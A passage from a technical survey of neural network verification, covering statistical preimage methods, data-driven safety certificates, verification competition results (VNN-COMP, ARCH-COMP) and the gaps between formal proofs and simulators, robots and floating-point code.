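The fourth step is necessary because the trees select boxes that look pure, and a box with few samples can look pure by chance. In a test on the lunar lander, skipping this step increased the share of wrongly included volume from 0.3% to 3.5% and the number of boxes from 42 to 190.

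These are the results for controllers that earlier sections have introduced. The last two methods guarantee their regions only statistically:

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Wrongly included | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0 | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
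| Cart-pole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0 | 32 s |
| Cart-pole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cart-pole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0 | 85 s |
| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
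| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe's advantage is largest on Dubinsrejoin, where it was the only method to reach the 90% target. In a separate test on artificial problems with up to 30 inputs, its coverage stayed above 75%. The experiments did not include images.

The guarantee on purity is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the printed formula covers one box at a time and, unlike ε-ProVe's, doesn't account for the number of boxes. Correcting for 1,000 candidate boxes would take about 2,760 samples per box, twice as many as without the correction, which is still little compute. Second, if a box already contains enough of the original samples, RF-ProVe accepts it without drawing new ones. Those samples helped to choose the box, so they are not an independent test of it.

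The guarantee on coverage has little practical use. It assumes that the preimage consists of fairly wide boxes, but the preimages of ReLU networks usually have slanted sides. It also requires enough training samples to fill every small cell of the domain. The four-input cart-pole task would need over a billion samples instead of 20,000. The coverage figures in the table are therefore estimates from 10,000 test samples, as they are for PREMAP.

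The errors in RF-ProVe's boxes probably lie near the corners, where a box extends past a slanted boundary. A user who wants to know roughly where a network behaves well may not mind this, but a controller that operates near such a corner could make the same error repeatedly. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a similar enumeration to train certificates, as a later section describes.

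### Certificates from recorded trajectories

For a controller, a sample can be a whole trajectory. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, use recorded trajectories to certify systems without any equations for their dynamics. They train a neural network V that assigns a number to every state, subject to three conditions:

- V is at most 0 on every starting state.
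- V is positive on every unsafe state.
- At each step of a trajectory, V rises by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on the starting states and its lowest value on the unsafe states, where T is the horizon.

A trajectory that starts in the starting set and meets the third condition can't reach the unsafe set within T steps. The researchers check the first two conditions on a dense set of points, which doesn't require knowing the dynamics. They can check the third only along the trajectories they recorded, so they need a statistical argument to extend it to new ones.

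The zero-failure rule doesn't apply directly, because the network V was trained on the same trajectories used to check it. The solution is to find a small subset of the trajectories, called a compression set, that would have produced the same V by itself. If 20 out of 1,000 trajectories are enough, the other 980 serve roughly as an independent test. The smaller the compression set, the lower the bound on the risk that a new trajectory breaks the conditions. This is a form of the scenario approach, a general theory of decisions based on random samples.

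With 1,000 trajectories of a two-variable system and 99.999% confidence, the upper bound on the probability of failure was 4.4% for a safety certificate and 2.6% for a certificate that the system reaches its goal. Without a certificate, the zero-failure rule gives a bound of 1.1% if none of the 1,000 trajectories fails. Training the safety certificate took about two hours, while counting failures took six seconds. With a larger unsafe set, which 1.3% of trajectories entered, the certificate's bound rose to 38.7%, compared with 3.8% from counting.

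So counting is better if the only aim is to bound the failure rate. But the certificate also provides a function over the states, which Rickard and colleagues want to use to design controllers.

Rickard and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that is meant to show something stronger, that the system is safe from every starting state. The earlier method uses known limits on how quickly the relevant functions can change to extend the conclusion from the samples to the points between them. For an electric motor with two variables, it took 257,149 samples at 99% confidence. Rickard and colleagues needed 1,000, but their guarantee allows 1% of trajectories to be unsafe. The number of samples the earlier method needs grows exponentially with the number of variables, and with four variables, even 10¹⁹ samples gave no useful confidence.

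All the guarantees for new trajectories require the recorded trajectories to be independent draws from the distribution the system will face later. A thousand test flights on one calm afternoon are not independent if the weather affects safety. The thousand steps of one flight are not independent either, so the method counts trajectories, not steps. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) contrasts this with methods that infer a system's behaviour from a single trajectory, which work if the system's inputs vary enough to reveal its dynamics.

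*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the scenario approach to train a controller and its certificate together for systems with random disturbances. It also offers a version based on proved bounds. The sample-based version scales better to many variables but allows a small chance of violation.

### Models that differ only on rare inputs

A small failure rate isn't enough when a network is supposed to carry out an exact computation. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, ask how many labelled examples it takes to establish that a model is right on every input. The number depends on which other models training could have produced, because the examples have to rule out every one that is wrong on some input.

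One of their examples is a circuit that receives two binary numbers and a proposed sum, and accepts if the sum is correct. It can be built from two threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. With a third gate, one can build a faulty circuit that accepts any proposed sum when the first number has one particular value, and works correctly otherwise.

There is one such faulty circuit for every possible first number, or about 4.3 billion for 32-bit numbers. Each test example contains only one first number, so it can expose at most one of these circuits. If there are fewer examples than faulty circuits, at least one faulty circuit will pass every test, even if an expert picks the examples.

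The general theorem covers every function that a threshold circuit of depth two or more can compute. Certifying such a function exactly requires testing all 2ⁿ inputs of n bits if the alternatives include all circuits of the same depth with one extra gate. For some of these functions, a polynomial number of examples would be enough without the extra gate. The same result holds for an idealised transformer that gains one attention head (a component that combines information from different positions in the text) and six extra numbers in its representation of each position.

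This is consistent with the zero-failure rule. A polynomial number of examples is enough for these models if we accept a fixed share of wrong answers. But an error rate of 0.1% over all 40-bit inputs still means about a billion wrong answers. If we allow only a polynomial number of wrong answers, we again need exponentially many examples.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for such rare errors in models that nobody had tampered with. They trained 150 small transformers to recognise correct sums for each of three number lengths, and kept only those that made no mistakes on large training and validation checks. They then tested the models on pairs of numbers held back from training:

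| Length of the numbers | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median number of errors in these models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 44 | 15.5 |

No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models failed on the same example, so exposing them all takes at least ten examples. A random sample needs about three million examples, or 96% of the test set, to have a 95% chance of exposing all ten.

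The theorem leaves several ways around the problem. The first is richer feedback. A trusted verifier that returns a counterexample whenever one exists would provide information that ordinary examples do not. Choosing each example based on earlier answers doesn't by itself help certify a correct model, because the theorem already allows for the best possible choice of examples.

Another option is to use the model's weights, as the exact and bound-based methods in earlier sections do. The theorem does not limit these methods, because it applies only to evidence from inputs and outputs. The difficulty is then computing time, because verification is coNP-complete in the worst case.

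Training may also make most of the faulty models unlikely, but the experiment provides mixed evidence on this. At 12 bits, 80% of the distinct errors involved just four of the 14 proposed sums tested for each pair, namely the correct sum and the three sums with one of its three highest bits flipped. Testing these sums first would therefore find errors faster, but one of the faulty models had no errors of this kind and would have passed.

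### When samples are enough

Sampling works well when some failures are tolerable and the tester can sample from the distribution the system will face in use. A warehouse robot that sometimes drops a parcel could meet both conditions. In that case, a few thousand independent trials give more information about the robot's performance than a proof about a simplified model of it.

A low violation rate can still be unacceptable if the system makes many decisions or if one failure is catastrophic. At a violation rate of 0.1%, a controller that makes a million decisions a day violates its requirement about 1,000 times a day. If a single violation could kill someone, the tester again needs billions of clean runs, or a proof that covers most cases.

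The guarantee also weakens when the system's use changes. If some conditions become up to ten times as common as they were in the test, a certified rate of 0.1% can rise to 1%. The test gives no bound for conditions that never occurred in it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) groups test cases into classes and reweights the results by how often each class is expected to occur in use. This can correct for a known difference between testing and use, but not for situations missing from the model.

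An adversary is the extreme case of such a change, because an attacker who finds one unsafe input can use it every time. Ordinary optimisation can have the same effect without any attacker. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studies environment simulators that are written by language models and used by a planner to choose its actions. If the simulator omits a rule that applies with probability r in each random test, N tests all miss the omission with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. The planner chooses its actions by search rather than at random, so it can go straight to the situations where the missing rule matters.

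## Competition results: which networks current tools can verify

Most results in the earlier sections come from researchers who tested their own tools on problems they chose. Two annual competitions allow a broader comparison. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) covers single networks, and the neural-network category of ARCH-COMP covers neural feedback systems.

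Most tools in these competitions work forward or by branch and bound, not backward. Their results matter for backward analysis because they show whether any of the unsafe preimage lies in the input domain, but the tools don't have to map the preimage. Neither competition scores preimage accuracy, so the coverage figures for PREMAP, INVPROP and BernBRS come from their developers' own tests.

### How VNN-COMP works

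An instance in VNN-COMP consists of one network, one property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. The organizers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The networks come in the standard ONNX format and the properties in the standard VNN-LIB format.

Under the scoring rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The best tool on each benchmark then receives a score of 100 and the others receive proportional scores, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

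For most instances, nobody knows in advance whether the property holds. When tools disagree, the organizers run the network on the claimed counterexample. If it violates the property, every tool that declared the property true loses points.

### The 2026 results

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 94%. A third of all instances come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers, and without that benchmark it solved 91%. In 1,182 of the solved instances, the tool found a counterexample, which means the safety property does not hold.

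The table shows its results on eleven of the 24 regular benchmarks:

| Network | Property | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | The ten published properties | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | Conditions hold in the whole state space | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | Output stays on one side of a limit | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
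| Sentence classifiers | Same label throughout a box | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid networks | Physical limits hold within a tolerance | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Large photo classifier (VGG16) | Robust to changes in selected pixels | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photo classifier, 200 classes | Local robustness | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
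| Photo classifiers, 100 classes | Local robustness | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small image classifiers | Local robustness, 30-second limit | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Vision transformers | Local robustness | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | Local robustness | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

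ACAS Xu is no longer a difficult test. Three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, including φ₇, on which Reluplex timed out in 2017. One of them, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 instances in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, excluding startup time.

Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, solved 3,108 regular instances without penalty. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

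The sentence classifiers are the entry closest to language models, but the proofs cover only a small part of the system. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the verified network, which has a single hidden layer, uses them to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Each instance covers a box around the encodings of several paraphrases of one sentence. Of these boxes, 61% contain a point that the network misclassifies, although that point may not correspond to any real sentence.

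### Which features go with solved instances

A network's number of inputs is a better guide to whether current tools can verify it than its number of parameters. In six regular benchmarks, the networks have at most six inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 390 of the 391 instances. Some of these networks have tens of millions of parameters, and several of the input domains cover the entire operating range. With so few inputs, a tool can keep dividing the domain until its bounds are tight enough.

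The tools solved instances on networks with thousands of inputs mainly because each instance covers a tiny range of inputs. In one benchmark, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025°, and the best tools solved 99 of 100 instances. The VGG16 properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. α,β-CROWN took 9 to 26 seconds on each of 15 VGG16 instances and over 17 minutes on each of the other three, which probably allow many more pixels to change.

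Training can matter more than the size of the domain. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that keeps their bounds tight, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for the four networks that classify small photos into ten classes:

| Permitted change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Images with a proved correct label | Timeouts |
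|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The larger change produced fewer timeouts because Kaulen had trained those networks to withstand it. But those networks also misclassify over 40% of unmodified images, so fewer timeouts do not show that a network is more useful.

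Activation functions and attention layers also affect whether tools can verify a network. No tool proved any property of the binarized traffic-sign classifiers, whose activations jump between −1 and 1. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers had already simplified them for verification. α,β-CROWN still failed to solve 77 of 200 instances within 100 seconds each, with pixel changes limited to 1/255.

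These comparisons between benchmarks are rough because time limits and selection rules differ. ReluSplitter provides a more controlled test by rewriting a network to have more undecided neurons while still computing the same function. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances. SuperSimple, a baseline that searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved 43%. Difficulty therefore depends partly on how a network represents a function, and better splitting can overcome some of that difficulty.

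### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. The published counts combine false claims of safety with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less serious:

| Tool | Penalties | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Most benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Logic puzzles |
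| ACT | 10 | Collision avoidance and shifted digit images |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | Logic puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. α,β-CROWN's penalty must also have been for an invalid counterexample, because no other tool answered that instance, so none produced a counterexample that could have refuted a claim of safety.

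Under that rule, a tool that wrongly declares a property true earns 10 points if no other tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks partly address this problem. One encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers as ReLU networks, much like Wurm's construction. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, each of which has at most 100 variables. The other, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that its designers hid from standard search methods. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and Vibecheck found 39, while no other tool found more than 14. Without those two entrants, most false claims of safety on this benchmark would have gone unnoticed.

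On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT declared all 200 instances safe, in about one second each, and received the top score. This could be a real advance, but ACT also gave wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools as a result. The scores are not enough to tell whether ACT's result is an advance or an error, so the table above uses the result for α,β-CROWN.

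Some answers that the competition counts as proofs do not prove the property. SobolBox declares a property true when sampling and optimization find no output near the unsafe set, and its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox made 115 such claims about ACAS Xu and received no penalty. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees.

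In 2026, the organizers tightened the rule for counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other "refuted" it. Now the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and only an exact violation counts against a proof. Rounding errors can still affect borderline cases, as the next section discusses. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce proofs of safety that a separate program can check.

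### Who chooses the problems

Tool developers also propose many of the benchmarks, and participants vote on which ones enter the regular track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, one of them with collaborators. One of the seven concerns the stability of a controlled quadrotor, and the team replaced the physical equations with a ReLU network so that the problem would contain no nonlinear functions other than ReLU. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 instances, and the next best tool solved nine. Since Vibecheck also succeeded, the problem does not suit only its proposers' methods.

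Teams can adjust their settings for each benchmark. To limit this, VNN-COMP asks benchmark proposers to generate instances from a random seed, and in 2025 participants had to fix their settings before the organizers released the final instances. A tool that does well on a familiar family of networks can still need expert adjustment on a new one. NeuralSAT is an exception, since its developers use the same settings for every benchmark.

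Selection can also make the tools look worse than they are. For the photo classifiers with 100 and 200 classes, the proposers removed images that a simple bound could verify. Kaulen's benchmark contains 60 instances, including 18 that had timed out after 1,000 seconds and another 18 that had taken more than 100 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of these 60 instances, but it had finished 95% of the 60,000 from which Kaulen drew them. Neither percentage gives the chance of success on a network from outside the competition.

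*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, one of which withdrew, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. In 2026 the competition grew to eleven teams with 13 tools, and had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won in both years. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, though without its penalties it would have placed third. The scores do not measure how much the tools improved, because they are relative to the best tool and the benchmarks change. The organizers are considering fixed benchmarks for that purpose.

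Tools can now handle more kinds of properties. VNN-LIB 2.0 can describe several networks, or several copies of one network, in a single property. The new benchmarks include 50 monotonicity queries on ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a violation in every one.

### Controllers in ARCH-COMP

The ARCH-COMP category is a "friendly" competition without a ranking. The participants agree on a set of systems, adjust their tools to each one, and submit software that the organizers run on the same hardware. The 2026 competition had four tools and 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). All four tools work forward from a system's starting set and enclose the states that the system can reach.

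These are results for three of the tools on nine problems. A time means that the tool proved the property:

| System | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
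| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | smaller starting set only | unknown | no result |

The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, so they are the best evidence here of how training affects verification. The designers trained the first on individual states and the second on whole sets of states. CORA verified the second about 180 times as fast as the first. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 640 parts for the first controller but only 25 for the second.

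The competition times for the unicycle and attitude control suggest that other forward tools may be faster than both FaBRIC and the forward method it outperformed on the unicycle. In Akinwande and colleagues' experiments, that forward method needed more than an hour and a half for one second of attitude control, whereas the competition tools covered three seconds in under eight seconds of computing. The figures are not directly comparable because the controllers, hardware and treatment of time differ.

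The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates the control continuously, whereas in the benchmarks it does so only at fixed intervals. On the single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement, while immrax found a starting state from which the controller fails under continuous control. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

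Little changed from 2025 to 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools and 12 benchmarks. One of the tools, NNV, did not return in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues reused the same benchmarks and found almost the same set of proved, violated and undecided problems. The main improvement was in JuliaReach's speed, for example from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum.

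No controller in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so network size is not the main obstacle. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on spacecraft docking to its nonlinear safety limit, which ties the permitted speed to the distance from the other spacecraft. JuliaReach proved the property only after halving the range of starting velocities. For the cart-pole, they suspect the frequent control updates. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can accumulate over 500 steps. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each side of the starting set to 40% of its length, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume.

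## Simulators, robots and deployed code: whether the guarantee survives outside the model

A proof about a controller covers what the verifier analysed, a network with exact real-number weights combined with equations for the physics. But the working system may not move as the equations predict, its processor rounds numbers, and engineers may have verified a simpler network than the one it runs.

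### Hamilton–Jacobi certificates

Hamilton–Jacobi analysis assigns each state x a value V(x), the worst safety violation that follows from x under the best possible control. If V(x) is at most 0, the system can stay safe forever. Computing V exactly is practical only for systems with a few state variables, so a neural Hamilton–Jacobi certificate replaces the exact V with a trained network.

A trained network can be wrong, so a verifier has to prove two conditions for every state. Let h(x) be a function that is positive exactly on the unsafe states, and let f(x) be the next state under a fixed controller:

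- If V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
- If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The states with V(x) ≤ 0 form the zero-sublevel set of V. The first condition ensures that this set contains no unsafe state, and the second ensures that the system never leaves it. Together, the two conditions prove safety for an unlimited number of steps.

In the earlier one-variable example, each step multiplies a positive state by 1.5 and leaves other states unchanged, and every x of at least 9 is unsafe. V(x) = x is a valid certificate because a system that starts at or below 0 never moves. V(x) = x − 5 is invalid because a system at x = 5 moves to 7.5 and leaves the set x ≤ 5. The states that break a condition are those above 10/3 and up to 5. These states form a preimage, and the certificate is valid exactly when that preimage is empty. Checking a certificate is therefore a backward check.

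Earlier training methods look for such states by adjusting one guess at a time, so they can miss whole regions of violations. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (October 2026), Clement and colleagues use probabilistic enumeration to find boxes where violations are likely. They draw states from these boxes, keep the ones that break a condition, and retrain the network on them. When the search stops finding violations, a mixed-integer program checks both conditions over the whole domain. It either certifies the network or returns a counterexample for further training, so errors in the enumeration can't invalidate the final proof.

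The table compares this method with an earlier one that uses the same verifier but searches locally. The certified share is the percentage of safe states that lie in the certified set, where "safe" means that a simulated run from the state stayed within the limits for 100 steps:

| System | State variables | Certified share, earlier method | Certified share, enumeration | Time, earlier method | Time, enumeration |
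|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

These are averages over three training runs, and the times varied widely between runs. Enumeration was faster on every system but certified slightly less of the cart-pole's safe states. Clement and colleagues attribute this to boxes fitting curved boundaries poorly. The certificates are small, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

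### A safety filter on a racing car

A safety filter, or shield, uses a certificate while the system is running. Before each step, it predicts where the main controller's action would lead. If the predicted state is in the certified set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes an action from the backup controller, for which the verifier proved the two conditions. The main controller can be any program, since the filter checks each of its actions.

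Clement and colleagues prove that a filtered system that starts in the certified set never leaves it. The theorem assumes that the filter predicts the main controller's actions correctly and that the network modeling the dynamics under the backup controller is exact throughout the certified set. They trained that network on samples, so an exact match is unlikely. They suggest verifying the second condition with a margin. If the network's prediction is off by at most e, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, proving V ≤ −Le at the predicted state would be enough, because V at the true next state is then at most 0. This requires a reliable value for e.

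The racing car's model also uses an approximation that is accurate only when the car's heading is close to the path's direction, and it treats the free space on either side of the car as constant, although that space changes as the car approaches an obstacle.

The researchers tested the filter in Isaac Sim, a physics simulator, with a steering delay of 0.11 seconds and disturbances to the car's heading and its perceived free space. Each controller drove five runs with randomly placed obstacles. The main controller alone collided in all five and the backup controller alone in four, but the filtered controller never collided. The filter intervened 58% of the time on average. Five runs without a collision only rule out a collision rate above 45% under these conditions, with 95% confidence.

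The proof applies only if a run starts inside the certified set and the simulated car follows the model, so the backup controller's four collisions do not contradict it. But they show that the proof does not cover the whole test. The filter also braked whenever the predicted state fell outside the certified set, a rule the theorem does not include. The collision-free runs are therefore evidence for the complete design, including the braking rule.

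Finally, the researchers tested the same certificate on a real one-tenth-scale car, on a track that was new to it. The car completed a run with six obstacles without violating a safety limit. This is encouraging because the certificate needed no retraining, but a single run can't establish a low failure rate.

Shen and Chou (2026) face the same gap in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, where a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block. Their planner encloses every state the learned model could reach, and they state that the guarantees hold for the learned dynamics. Their hardware test was only qualitative. They propose adding a bound on the model's error, for example from conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to find a limit that a new error will rarely exceed. A verifier can then treat the error as a disturbance within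 that limit. The resulting guarantee would be statistical, because it would not hold when the error exceeded the limit.

### When the model and the simulator disagree

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, checked a highway-driving network against both a formal model and a simulator. They first used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car following another in a single lane never hits it, however long the journey, if every action leaves enough room to stop. The proof allows reaction time and braking force to vary within limits. It reduces collision avoidance to a property of the network alone. Whenever the car can still stop safely, the network must choose an action that keeps this true.

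The researchers then found that the simulator did not follow its written specification, under which the action "brake" always slows a moving car. In the default settings, the action instead lowers a target speed by 5. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15, so it would accelerate. The researchers changed the setting and trained a new network.

Their verifier returned 14,917 input regions where this network breaks the property. Simulated drives based on these regions produced 538 crashes with the simulator's usual traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538. The simulated drivers rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

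In 1,000 further tests in which the car in front braked hard, the car controlled by the network crashed 99.6% of the time. A monitor that replaced unsafe actions reduced the crash rate to zero, as did a filter that chose the safe action the network rated highest.

A second network, trained with frequent emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 such tests. The verifier, which searches specifically for violations, still found 11,059 regions containing them, and simulations based on those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking car in front. The results are compatible because 1,000 runs without a crash show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about 0.3%, and only for starting states like those tested.

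Some of the simulated crashes contradicted the proof. In 181 cases with usual traffic and 40 with a braking car in front, the car crashed even when it made a full emergency stop from a state that the proof classifies as safe. These crashes happened because the simulator calculated motion in time steps that were too long. With shorter steps they disappeared, while nearly all the crashes caused by the network remained. In this case the formal model was more accurate than the simulator. Prebet and colleagues caution that this will not always be true, and without a written specification it would have been hard to decide which of the two to correct.

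### Proofs about stand-in networks

If a verifier can't handle a system, researchers can build a similar system that it can handle. Albool and Shoukry did this twice with BernBRS.

Their first stand-in was the linear approximation of HalfCheetah described earlier, which covers up to one second before a fall. They built it along a simulated path that should match the recorded fall. For four of the five falls, the path differed from the recording by at most 4% of the half-width of the narrower box of states they analysed. For the fifth, it differed by up to 1.6 half-widths, so it left the box.

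The linear model can also reach physically unrealistic states. In some of the analysed loops, state values reached a million, far beyond any joint angle or speed of the simulated robot. BernBRS's conclusions remain correct for the linear equations in such cases, but those equations no longer describe a running robot. As a check, the researchers took states from which the robot was certain to fall in the linear model and replayed them in the original simulator. They warn that the linear model and the simulator can diverge over longer periods, for instance when a foot touches the ground at a different moment.

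The second stand-in was for part of TinyBERT, a small language model that the researchers had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They kept its first three blocks and replaced the last block and classifier with a "student" network trained to imitate those two parts. The student gave the same answer as TinyBERT on 99.2% of 872 test sentences, so it disagreed on about seven.

They then took 43 sentences that both networks classified correctly and varied one word in each. The last block receives that word as 312 numbers, and the input domain allowed each number to change by up to one standard deviation. On average, about 147 of the 21,619 candidate words fell inside a sentence's input domain, which gave 6,321 substitutions in total. BernBRS proved that the student keeps its label for 6,320 of them, and TinyBERT kept its label for all 6,321.

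This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because TinyBERT never changed its label in the test and a method that always predicted "no change" would have matched it perfectly. A harder test would include substitutions that change TinyBERT's label and check whether the student's certified region excludes them. The experiment supports the stand-in only for small changes to one word in sentences that both networks classify correctly. Albool and Shoukry state that it gives no guarantee for TinyBERT.

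### Real numbers and floating-point code

A deployed network may not compute the same function as the verified one, even with the same weights, because most verifiers model arithmetic on real numbers, while processors use rounded floating-point numbers.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. At x = 15 it equals 15/16, or 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286 it should be slightly higher, but ordinary 32-bit code returns 0.93749994, which is lower.

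The error comes from adding 1. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000095 apart, but between 16 and 32 the gaps are twice as wide. The sum 16.00000286 falls in one of these wider gaps, and the processor rounds it up to about 16.00000381. The denominator therefore grows proportionally more than the numerator, and the result decreases. SoftSign provably never decreases over the real numbers, but the code violates this property.

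The order of additions matters too. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, then 1, gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000, because the 1 is lost in rounding, so the total is 0. The ONNX file format does not fix the order of operations, so two computers can get different outputs from the same network file.

Rounding may have little effect on typical properties. Manino and colleagues translated VNN-COMP benchmarks into C code and reran the known counterexamples. Of 208 violated properties, 206 still had a working counterexample in the code, which suggests that most violations are large enough to survive rounding. The researchers could not run the same check on properties that verifiers had proved, because no finite set of test runs confirms a proof.

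One remedy is to verify the code itself. Software verifiers can analyse exact floating-point behaviour, and engineers already use them on ordinary programs. To test them on neural networks, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They determined most of the correct answers in advance, either by designing the problem around a known answer or by trying every possible floating-point input.

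Eight verifiers had 15 minutes of computing time per program. On average, they gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. They gave no answer for the rest:

| Tool | Correct | Wrongly reported a violation | Wrongly declared safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
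| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
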